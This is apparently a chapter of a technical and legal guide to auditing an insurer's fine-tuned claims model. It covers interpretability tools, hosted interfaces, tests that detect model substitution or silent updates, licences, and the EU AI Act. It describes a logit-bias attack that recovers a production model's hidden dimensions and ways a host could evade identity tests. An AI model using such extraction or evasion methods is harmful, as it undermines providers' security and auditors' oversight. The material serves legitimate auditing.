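| | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A, original | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.002 |
| Weight A, rounded | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Weight B, original | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.002 |
| Weight B, rounded | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

If fine-tuning changes two weights by the same amount, rounding can erase one change and make the other five times too large. Across billions of weights, such errors partly cancel, so the model can still write sensible text. They are a bigger problem for methods that subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, because the changes these methods look for can be smaller than the rounding errors.

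The tester may therefore need two versions of the model. The 16-bit weights are better for comparisons with the base model. But if the insurer's customers get replies from a 4-bit version, the tester should confirm any finding on that version too, since rounding could have weakened the fault or added a new one. Heithoff and colleagues planned to study how quantisation affects probes and other work with activations, but had not yet done so.

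### Tools that don't come with the model

The tester now has a working model but may have no sparse autoencoder for it. An autoencoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e), x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the grids W_e and W_d and the lists b_e and b_d so that x̂ is close to x while few features are active at once. The trained autoencoder depends on how one model represents information at one point in the network, so an autoencoder for layer 50 is of little use at layer 20 or in a model with a different architecture.

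An autoencoder with 65,536 features for one layer of Llama 70B has two grids of weights, which together hold 2 × 8,192 × 65,536, or about 1.07 billion weights. Autoencoders for all 80 layers would have 86 billion, more than the model's own 70 billion. Developers therefore tend to choose a few layers. One release in Neuronpedia's *fall update* covers seven layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Neuronpedia also offers a related tool for Llama 3.3 70B on Hugging Face with "L53" in its name, which presumably refers to a single layer.

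Making a full set of autoencoders takes a lot of computing power and storage. In 2024, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues made Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, which are much smaller than the insurer's. They used over a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3 and stored about 20 million gigabytes of activations.

Training one autoencoder for one layer is a much smaller job. Suppose the tester trains it on 800 million tokens. Running a 70-billion-weight model takes about 2 × 70 billion calculations per token, or 1.1 × 10^20 in total. At 4 × 10^14 calculations per second, a realistic speed for a fast graphics processor, the run takes 78 processor-hours, and training the autoencoder adds only a few more. The tester would still have to find out what the 65,536 features mean, probably by having a language model label them.

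It may be possible to reuse an autoencoder made for the base model. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda, 2024) tested this on three pairs of models, each a base model and its version fine-tuned for chat. The autoencoders transferred well for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model but failed for the first Gemma 2B. After further training on 5 million tokens from the chat model, the autoencoder for the Mistral base model did about as well as a new one trained on 800 million.

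This is encouraging for the insurer, whose training on claims letters probably changed the activations less than chat training usually does. The tester can check by running the same letters through both models and measuring how much of the variation in each model's activations the autoencoder reproduces. A large drop on the custom model, say from 80% to 50%, would mean the autoencoder doesn't fit it.

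A small drop is harder to interpret. If the training added one new pattern that makes up 0.5% of the variation, an autoencoder could miss it entirely, and the share of variation it explains would still fall only from 80% to about 79.6%. Yet that pattern might be causing the refusals. An old autoencoder works best when a fault involves concepts that the base model already had. The AI governance features that helped the agent in AuditBench are probably an example.

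### From activations to a first result

A probe needs none of these tools. The tester runs the model on 2,000 letters, half of them about covered claims. At about 500 tokens each, the letters total about a million tokens.

Saving every activation is impractical. At 2 bytes per number, the 8,192 activations from one layer take up 16,384 bytes per token. All 80 layers take up about 1.3 MB per token, or 1.3 TB for the 2,000 letters. This counts only the activations that each layer passes on, and a platform with 34 hook points can produce much more data.

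But the probe doesn't need most of this. If the tester saves the activations for only the last token of each letter at one layer, the total is 2,000 × 16,384 bytes, or 33 MB. This is 40,000 times smaller, and small enough to send in one or two emails. The last token is a sensible choice because the model has processed the whole letter by then. Goyal and colleagues got most of their benefit from a single layer near the output, so a layer there is a reasonable one to try first.

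The tester then trains a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. Its score on the training letters is uninformative because, with 8,192 activations per letter and only 2,000 letters, it can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even with random labels. The tester should therefore train it on perhaps 1,500 letters and test it on the other 500.

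Suppose the probe gets 90% of the new letters right. With 500 letters, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.3 percentage points, so luck can't explain the result. Other differences between the letters could, if those about covered claims happen to be longer or come from one department. Running the original Llama on the same letters is a useful comparison. If a probe on its activations does equally well, fine-tuning probably hasn't damaged the model's ability to recognise cover.

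### Whose computers to use

NNsight, TransformerLens and interp-engine are free to install, so all of this can happen on the insurer's own computers and the weights can stay in-house. But the insurer needs spare graphics processors, because a server set up for customers may not give access to activations. It also needs staff who can install the platform and fix it when it breaks. With this setup, the insurer can see the tester's code and test letters, which matters if the report is meant to convince a regulator.

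If the insurer sends the model to the tester instead, the tester takes care of the hardware and can work without the insurer watching. The main obstacle is that the insurer can't take back a copy of the weights. File size is hardly an obstacle, since 140 GB takes about 19 minutes to send at one gigabit per second. If the insurer trained a rank-16 adapter on all the main weight matrices in Llama, the adapter would have about 207 million weights, or 0.4 GB, and would take about three seconds to send.

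As a compromise, the insurer can install NDIF's software on its own server and have the tester send experiments to it. Heithoff and colleagues did roughly this with public models at a German university. Their eight graphics processors served 16 researchers from seven European countries over about six weeks, with more than 700 requests on the busiest day. Some users waited up to 30 minutes to download activations, and models spread over several processors occasionally crashed. Most requests succeeded, though, and about half of the users who gave feedback estimated that it saved them 10% to 30% of their time.

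Keeping the model loaded saves time in repeated experiments. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that the time to set up a model on a computing cluster grew almost in proportion to its size, while a request to a preloaded model skipped that step. But a loaded model occupies the processors even when nobody is testing, and in the German pilot, other models couldn't use the processors' spare memory.

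A diagram in *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents NNsight as a way to probe a large model without taking custody of its weights. But the weights could still leave the server, because NNsight can read them as well as the activations, and a tester could ask the server to save and return them. The insurer would have to block such requests and limit how much data leaves the server. With a limit of 33 MB per request, which is enough for the probe, copying all 140 GB would take more than 4,000 requests, which the insurer should notice. Secure hardware can offer stronger protection.

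The insurer also takes on a risk that the tester normally bears, because its server runs experiments that someone else wrote. In the 2024 design, NNsight sends the intervention graph as JSON, a plain data format, and the server carries out only the operations the graph lists. This is safer than accepting any Python program, for much the same reason that safetensors is safer than Pickle. The insurer should check that the version it installs still works this way, and should keep the server away from its customer records whether or not it does.

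## Testing a custom model through a hosting company's interface

Suppose the insurer has moved its Llama model to Amazon's cloud and has made a third custom model by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the same claims letters. The tester can reach both models only by sending requests to their hosts, so which tests are possible depends on what each interface accepts and returns.

### What two hosts offer

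Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import runs models whose weights the owner uploads. Amazon's guide, *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model*, lists the architectures it accepts, including several generations of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, as well as gpt-oss. An owner can import a model trained from scratch only if it uses a listed architecture. A text model's weights must be under 200 GB, so the insurer's Llama fits in 16-bit form, at 140 GB, but not in 32-bit form.

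AWS's *Invoke your imported model* describes raw-text and chat formats for requests. In its examples, the question "How is the rainbow formed?" takes 7 tokens as raw text and 41 as a chat message, presumably because the chat template adds the rest. With raw text, the tester controls the whole prompt and can write the start of the model's reply. The three best tools in AuditBench needed this kind of control.

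Bedrock also returns log-probabilities on request. According to BrainAI Pro's *Unlock model insights with log probability support for Amazon Bedrock Custom* (2025), a summary of an AWS post, they cover both the prompt and the reply. The tester can therefore send Bedrock the insurer's replies as part of a prompt and compare the log-probabilities, as with the uploaded copy.

With OpenAI's service, the customer instead uploads training examples, and OpenAI fine-tunes its own model on them. When the job finishes, the customer gets the new model's name, which the tester can use in requests, but OpenAI keeps the weights. A user wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that supervised fine-tuning was available only for GPT-4.1 variants, and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini.

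| | Bedrock Custom Model Import | OpenAI fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Those with a listed architecture | Some of OpenAI's own |
| Weights | The owner keeps the file it uploaded | OpenAI keeps them |
| Log-probabilities | Yes | Yes for ordinary GPT-4.1 in 2025, for a few tokens at each position |
| Activations | No | No |
| Prefilling | Yes, with raw text | Probably not, since GPT-4.1 takes chat messages |

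The lack of activations is less of a problem on Bedrock, because the tester can study the uploaded file on another machine and use Bedrock only to confirm the findings. The tester can't do this with the GPT-4.1 model.

OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, the service has been closed since July 2026 to organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and active customers won't be able to create new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. After January, the tester won't be able to train a comparison model on letters that the insurer has checked.

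### Why hosts restrict log-probabilities

Charnock and colleagues warn that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size. This is possible because of the model's last step, which multiplies its final list of activations h by a grid of weights W to get the logits, z = Wh. W has one row per token in the vocabulary and one column per activation, usually with far more rows than columns.

Suppose a model has two final activations, a and b, and a vocabulary of four tokens with logits a, b, a + b and a − b. One query might give the logits (2, 1, 3, 1) and another (1, 3, 4, −2). Every other list the model can produce is a combination of these two, such as their sum, (3, 4, 7, −1). An outsider who keeps sending queries will never find a third independent list, and can conclude that the model has two final activations.

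An outsider could do the same to gpt-oss-20b by collecting slightly more than 2,880 complete lists and counting the patterns with singular value decomposition. Log-probabilities work almost as well as logits, because subtracting a constant from each list adds at most one pattern.

Hosts rarely return log-probabilities for every token, but in early 2024 some let users add a number to any token's logit, a setting called logit bias. Suppose "late" has a logit of 5 and "fraud" has a logit of −3, too low to appear among the few tokens shown. If an outsider adds 10 to the logit for "fraud", it rises to 7, and "fraud" now appears with a log-probability 2 higher than that of "late". Subtracting the 10 gives the true difference, −8. Repeating this for every token recovers all the logits, up to a constant shared by all of them.

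Carlini and colleagues described this attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For under $20, they found that two small OpenAI models had 1,024 and 2,048 final activations. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated that the larger gpt-3.5-turbo had about 4,096, using less than $1,000 worth of queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make such attacks harder.

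Some hosts still return short lists of log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tested 710 working endpoints (each one model at one host) on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. Of these endpoints, 23% returned log-probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens at each position, which is too few for Diff Mining.

Finlayson and colleagues also point out that the same pattern can help an auditor identify a model. In the four-token example, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, so a list such as (2, 1, 4, 1) must come from a different model. But an adapter that changes only earlier layers leaves W unchanged, so the check could confirm the base model and still miss a swapped adapter.

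### Comparing the hosted model with a trusted copy

A host might swap in a weaker or more heavily rounded model, but it might also change a model without meaning to deceive anyone. For example, AWS overrides a setting in imported Llama 3 models that affects how they represent positions in long texts. If the insurer trained its model with different values for that setting, the hosted version could read long letters differently from the original.

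Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a sample of the host's replies with a sample from a trusted copy. They measure the gap between the two with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

In this formula, p and p′ are two replies from the trusted copy, q and q′ are two replies from the host to the same prompt, and E is the average over many pairs. The function k measures how similar two replies are. The version that worked best counts the positions where they have the same token, and we can scale it so that identical replies score 1. If both samples come from the same model, a pair with one reply from each source is on average as similar as a pair from a single source, and the MMD is zero.

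Suppose the trusted copy answers a letter with "we can pay" and "we can help", while the host answers "we cannot pay" twice. The two trusted replies match in two of three positions, and the host's two replies match in all three. Pairs of one trusted reply and one host reply match in half the positions on average. The MMD is 2/3 + 1 − 2 × 1/2, or about 0.67.

Such a gap could easily be due to chance with so few replies, so the tester collects more and repeatedly shuffles them into two random groups. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the models differ.

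Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had quantised or watermarked (adjusted so that their text carries a hidden statistical mark). With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected the change in a median of 77.4% of trials. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints at nine hosts, all of which claimed to serve one of four Llama models. Eleven endpoints produced outputs that differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed the test, and the outputs of one were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Each audit cost less than $1.

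Passing the test doesn't prove that a host uses the original weights. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, even though the company had disclosed that it used quantisation. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and say the company did not see the research before publication.

The insurer's tester can use this method on the Llama model because the insurer has a trusted copy. No such copy of the GPT-4.1 model exists outside OpenAI, so the tester can only compare the model's replies with earlier ones from the same endpoint, and would miss a mistake that was there from the beginning.

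### Partial substitution and rounded weights

A host could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. This is harder to detect because honest hosts also differ from each other in their settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) runs each reply through the claimed model and scores how surprising the reply's tokens are compared with what the model would normally write. It then adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, until the average score is as close to zero as possible. This removes much of the effect of settings that shift every reply.

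Replies count as suspicious if they remain more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. Running the claimed model under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations sets the threshold for raising an alarm.

With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. When Mei and colleagues replaced 10% of the replies with another model's, it flagged the endpoint in at least 69% of audits in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost at most 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Mei and colleagues also adjusted Gao and colleagues' test to accept the same range of honest settings, and it then caught none of the 10% substitutions it was tested on.

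The method was worst at detecting replacement replies from a previous release of the claimed model. When these replies were long and came from the developer's own platform, it detected them in at most 7% of audits, even when they made up a quarter of the sample. This is worrying for a custom model because a host might serve the insurer's previous fine-tune by mistake.

Detecting a complete substitution is easier. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang et al., 2026) describes a test that asks the model to choose from a set of letters, numbers or colours, because models have different favourites. The test repeats five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with those from a trusted endpoint. For the four models in the paper's cost analysis, it was right more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. But the paper's 16 models did not include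 two customers' fine-tunes of the same base model, which might well have the same favourites. A dishonest host could also recognise the questions and send them to the right model.

Quantisation is harder to detect reliably. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the number of queries needed as ln(1/δ)/(εq), where δ is the accepted chance of a miss, ε is the share of requests that go to the 4-bit copy, and q is the chance that a reply from that copy reveals the quantisation. This is Srivastava's formula for rare triggers divided by q. If δ is 5%, ε is 10% and q is 20%, the tester needs about 150 queries. However, q depends on the model and the questions. In Mei and colleagues' study, hosts that openly used 4-bit weights almost always passed the test when replies were short.

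Goyal and colleagues' probes could detect some substituted answers from a model's activations, but neither of the insurer's hosts provides activations. Another option is secure hardware, which issues a signed statement about which code ran.

### Watching for silent updates

A model can change the day after it passes an identity test. Chauvin and colleagues designed their 2025 method to be cheap enough to run every hour. The tester sends the letter "x" ten times, asks for one token each time, and averages the log-probabilities for each possible token. A shift in these averages suggests a change in the model or the software running it.

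On models with small deliberate changes, the method reached an AUROC of 0.92. It would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test, which reached an AUROC of 0.67. The method was less reliable at detecting small LoRA updates.

Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, nearly all in models with public weights. None of the hosts they contacted confirmed a change, so some of the 37 may be false alarms.

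*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, which needs only the model's replies. The tester looks for prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost tied. At the lowest temperature, the model normally picks the most likely token every time, but with a tie it may pick either. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, and one of the two tokens then disappears from the replies.

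Over 23 days, the method detected lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The method did not work on Amazon's own gpt-oss endpoints, which hide the model's reasoning and therefore its first token.

| Test | What the tester needs | Requests per test | Reported cost |
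|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Replies from a trusted copy | 250 | Under $1 |
| Miao and colleagues | Replies from a trusted endpoint | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 |
| Mei and colleagues | The claimed model's weights | 200 | Up to $0.16, plus processor time |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | Log-probabilities | 10 | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | Replies at the lowest temperature | 15 | $2.20 a year, hourly |

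Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three a year even if the model never changed. The tester should repeat the test, or use a different one, before accusing a host.

### Other reasons for different results

Hosts sometimes add text, such as a default system prompt, to a request before it reaches the model. When Mei and colleagues' method was tested on an endpoint that openly did this, it flagged the endpoint in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. *Forty Questions* (2026) suggests comparing the number of input tokens billed with the number sent. Fifteen of 19 endpoints appeared to serve the claimed model despite unusual counts. A normal count doesn't rule out hidden text, because five models received the current date without charge.

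Owners can combine imported models with Guardrails, AWS's safety filter (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import*). If the insurer uses it, the tester should send the same letters with the filter on and off.

Routing can send identical requests to different hosts or machines. *KBF* (2026), another identity test, dealt with this by fixing the host and turning off fallback routing when collecting reference replies. A host's own routing is harder to control. Chauvin and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

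Bedrock also unloads idle models, so the first requests after a quiet period may return an error while the model reloads. A test script that doesn't separate these errors from the model's responses could count them as refusals.

Random sampling produces different replies even when everything else is fixed. Suppose the insurer's model wrongly refuses one letter 20% of the time. A tester who sends it ten times has a 38% chance of seeing at most one refusal and a 12% chance of seeing four or more, so one tester could get one refusal and another could get four from the same model. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it, because the logits can shift slightly depending on the hardware and on which other customers' requests the host is processing at the same time.

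### What to record

*Ventor-QTest* (2026) recommends fixing the prompts, the number of repetitions and the rules for sorting replies before the first query, then keeping every reply, including those that don't fit the expected format. For the insurer's models, the tester should record:

- the exact text of each request, including the system prompt, and the chat template if the tester has it
- the host, region, model name and version, and the time of each request
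- the temperature, other sampling settings, length limit and random seed, if the interface accepts one
- whether a safety filter was on, and which version
- every raw reply and error message, with log-probabilities, token counts and the stated reason why the reply ended
- the results of a short identity test at the start and end of the audit
- for an imported model, the hashes of the weight and configuration files and the date of the import.

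The tester should keep these records outside the host's tools. OpenAI plans to shut down its Evals platform, where customers can run and store tests, on 30 November 2026. Once OpenAI retires the base model of the insurer's GPT-4.1 fine-tune, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat the tests on the fine-tune. The insurer can import its Llama model again for as long as Bedrock accepts the architecture, or run the model file elsewhere.

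## Permissions for testing a fine-tuned model: licences, service terms and law

The insurer can agree to tests of its own model, but other companies control the base model, the servers and often part of the tester's tool. Each has its own terms, so a test that works technically may still break a contract or a law.

A hypothetical insurer sells policies in Europe and the United States and runs its fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on a cloud service. It hires a diagnostic company, which receives a copy of the weights and also queries the hosted model. The company's tool sends every letter and reply to a commercial language model, which judges whether any refusal was justified. Permission for the test depends on Meta's licence, the host's terms, the terms of the judging model's provider, and the insurer's contract with the diagnostic company.

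### The base model's licence

The Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement, dated 6 December 2024, allows the insurer to use, copy, modify and distribute the model. It doesn't forbid examining the weights, so the insurer needs no further permission from Meta to use probes or sparse autoencoders, or to fine-tune the model again. Meta's acceptable-use policy still applies.

Anyone who distributes a modified Llama must include the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". Sending one copy to a contractor may not count as distribution, but including the licence is easy. If the diagnostic company uses Llama or its outputs to train a model that it then distributes, such as an introspection adapter, the new model's name must begin with "Llama".

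The licence can also restrict what the insurer does with a finding. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that users of Llama 2 could lose access if they used its outputs in intellectual property litigation. Llama 3.3 has a similar clause for licensees who sue over infringement by the model or its outputs. If a test showed that the base model reproduces the insurer's published guides and the insurer sued, it could lose its licence.

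The insurer's smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, is released under the Apache License 2.0, a standard software licence from 2004. Anyone who distributes a changed version must include the licence and mark the changed files.

### The host and the judging model

Cloud hosts commonly forbid customers from reverse engineering the service and restrict security tests that could affect other customers. Whether a test breaks such a rule depends on what it examines. For example, log-probabilities can reveal a model's number of final activations. That number is public for the imported Llama model, but OpenAI keeps it secret for the insurer's GPT-4.1 fine-tune, and the insurer can't consent on OpenAI's behalf to queries that would reveal it.

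Identity tests are a borderline case because they check the host as well as the model. The queries look like ordinary traffic, but a published finding that the host has rounded the weights is arguably a benchmark of its service. Some hosts set conditions on publishing benchmarks, such as a requirement to include enough detail for others to repeat them. The insurer should check the host's terms before it promises a public report.

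The judging model's provider has a contract with the diagnostic company, not with the insurer. Providers commonly forbid customers to use a model's replies to develop a competing model. Using verdicts to diagnose a claims model shouldn't break this rule, but if the diagnostic company trains its own judge on 100,000 verdicts to replace the commercial one, it may well do so.

The content of the transcripts can also breach the provider's terms. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many common safety tests. Claims letters are harmless, but a tester who also checks whether the model complies with dangerous requests will send those requests and the model's replies to the judge. The provider could then suspend the company's account during the audit. To reduce this risk, the company can ask the provider for written permission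 first, or run an openly available model as the judge on its own computers.

All these companies can change their service terms, and the version in force on the day of the test usually applies, so the tester should save a dated copy with the test records.

### What the diagnostic company may keep

The insurer has the most room to negotiate with the diagnostic company, which has commercial reasons to keep what it receives. For example, a customer's model with a diagnosed fault would be useful training data for an introspection adapter. A clause that lets the company use uploads "to improve its services" might permit this.

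The insurer could require the company to delete the weights, including backups, by a fixed date and not to use them to train other tools. Activations need the same protection as the letters, since someone may be able to use them to recover parts of the text. The findings are also sensitive, because a fraudster could exploit a prompt that makes the model approve an uncovered claim. The contract should therefore settle who owns the findings, who may publish them and when. AI laboratories also negotiate confidentiality terms with their outside assessors.

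In both the EU and the US, information counts as a trade secret only if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An insurer that uploads its model without a confidentiality agreement could therefore weaken its claim to trade secret protection, even if nobody misuses the file.

| Test | Is the insurer's consent enough? |
|---|---|
| Train a probe on the Llama weights, on the insurer's computers | Yes, within Meta's licence |
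| Send invented letters to the hosted model | Usually, if the host treats this as ordinary use |
| Try to get into the host's servers | No, the host must agree |
| Work out the number of activations in the GPT-4.1 fine-tune | No, OpenAI must agree |
| Send harmful transcripts to a commercial judging model | No, its provider's terms apply |
| Send real customers' letters to the judging model | No, data protection law applies |

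### Personal data in the transcripts

Claims letters can mention illnesses, debts and family disputes. A model fine-tuned on them can reveal these details even when tested with invented letters, because models sometimes repeat their training data. At an October 2024 workshop described on the blog Freedom to Tinker, the researcher Nicholas Carlini discussed attacks that make a model reveal personal information from its training data.

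The insurer can't waive its customers' rights. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a contractor that processes personal data for the insurer needs a contract with it, and may bring in another processor only with the insurer's written authorisation. If the judging model's provider acts as a processor, the diagnostic company needs that authorisation before adding the model to its tool. The insurer should also ask how long the provider stores the transcripts and whether it trains on them.

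In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) suggests limiting the data collected and obscuring sensitive details before storing them. But obscuring details can hide the fault. If the insurer's model refuses every claim from one postcode, and the tool deletes postcodes, nobody reading the transcripts will see the pattern. The tool could instead replace each postcode with a code that stays the same throughout the test, but only in the judge's copy, so that the model under test still gets the original letter.

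Longpre and colleagues expect a researcher who comes across other people's data to stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies. This makes sense when the discovery is accidental, but a tester hired to measure how often the model leaks its training letters can't stop at the first one. The insurer could compare the model's replies with those letters on its own computers and give the tester only the number of matches.

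### A safe harbour for testers without a contract

The diagnostic company has the insurer's permission, but many researchers test commercial models without being invited. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments to protect these researchers.

The first is a legal safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue anyone who tests its model in good faith and follows its rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat the research as authorised under the US law against unauthorised computer access. It would also bring no copyright claims for bypassing technical protections, and would waive any of its own terms that restricted the research.

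The second is a technical safe harbour. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, have an independent party review applications for access, and let researchers appeal against suspensions. In return, researchers would test only the systems covered, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One was an artist investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied protected works. Some companies already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. The evidence that researchers were deterred more widely is weaker, because it comes from informal discussions among the co-authors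 and their colleagues. The co-authors acknowledge that this leaves out people who were deterred from doing such research at all.

One objection is that malicious users could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on a later judgement of what the person did, and that illegal conduct would stay illegal. Judging conduct afterwards works better for the legal safe harbour than for the technical one, because a company has to decide whether to block an account while the suspicious requests are still arriving. They therefore suggest that universities or non-profit organisations vet researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. They concede that this approach would be severely limited if companies accepted only a few partners.

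A company can promise not to bring civil claims against testers, but it can't prevent a prosecution. Generating some kinds of image can be a crime whatever the purpose. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that good-faith security research should not lead to charges, but this is a policy rather than a law, and a test for bias or false refusals may not count as security research.

Developers have only partly adopted the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, concluded in a policy brief on the paper that none of the seven developers studied offered comprehensive protection.

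In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, according to CyberScoop. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic and Goldman Sachs among its customers but names no company that had adopted the safe harbour.

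These promises cover only systems that the adopter owns or controls. If the insurer adopted them, a researcher could test the claims model without fearing a lawsuit from the insurer, but the promises would not bind the host or the judging model's provider. The researcher may also not know whom to tell about a flaw. At the 2024 workshop, Carlini noted that a flaw in a model's interface affects the developer and every company that builds on the model. A flaw in Llama could likewise affect many fine-tuned copies besides the insurer's.

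### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and for the systems built on them. The company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market is its provider. The Act doesn't specify when fine-tuning makes someone the provider of a new model, as the law firm Orrick explains in its guide *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

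The European Commission's guidelines (2025) say that a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. The indicative threshold is fine-tuning that uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Suppose the insurer fine-tuned Llama on 100,000 letters and replies of 500 tokens each, or 50 million tokens. The computing power for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, and the number of weights hasn't changed, so we can compare tokens alone. Meta used about 15 trillion, so the threshold of one third is about 5 trillion, or 100,000 times what the insurer used.

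A fine-tuner who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead, which for most models is a third of 10^23 calculations, or about 3.3 × 10^22. Training a model with 70 billion weights takes about 6 × 70 billion calculations per token, so the insurer would reach this threshold at about 79 billion tokens, still 1,600 times as many as it used. If the original model is classed as posing systemic risk, the threshold is 100 times higher.

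Computing power is a crude measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model, since a small amount of fine-tuning can remove much of the model's safety training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also states that the guidelines are not legally binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will enforce it according to its own interpretation.

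A fine-tuner who does become a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case, the modified model is also treated as posing systemic risk, and the fine-tuner has to notify the Commission and meet the stricter duties. When a model is fine-tuned through an interface, as GPT-4.1 is, the guidelines treat control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who made the modification. OpenAI controls GPT-4.1's weights, so the insurer is even less likely to count as the provider.

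Training from scratch doesn't automatically make the insurer a provider either. The Commission generally treats a model that generates text as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations, but makes an exception for models without significant generality. A model that can only draft claims letters might qualify. Keeping a general-purpose model in-house wouldn't necessarily exempt the insurer, because the Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that affect people's rights.

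The rules can also help the insurer's tester, because providers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on those models information about their architecture, limitations and training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, but the Commission doesn't count a licence as open-source if it imposes extra conditions above a certain number of users. The Llama 3.3 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate one. On the Commission's reading, Meta can't use the exemption for Llama, but OpenAI probably can for gpt-oss, which has an Apache licence. Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply because it released Llama 3.3 before August 2025.

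### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. Article 92, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model to check the provider's compliance if the information it requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks in the most advanced models. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

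The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, details the access that the Commission can request. The Commission can request the weights, the source code and access to the hosting infrastructure, and can ask to inspect and change the system's state while using the model. It may demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The access has to suit the evaluation's purpose, and the Commission must specify the technical means and the deadline.

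The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the test questions stay secret from it. Private testers rarely get such secrecy, since a host normally sees every request they send.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider, or had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. A diagnostic company that works for AI developers might therefore have trouble qualifying. The experts must also keep business secrets confidential and maintain security protocols.

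On 29 August 2026, the AI Office used its powers to request information for the first time, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked some providers about security and independent outside evaluations of their models, and more than 30 companies about training data and copyright. The requests are legally binding, and the office can run its own evaluation if the answers are insufficient.

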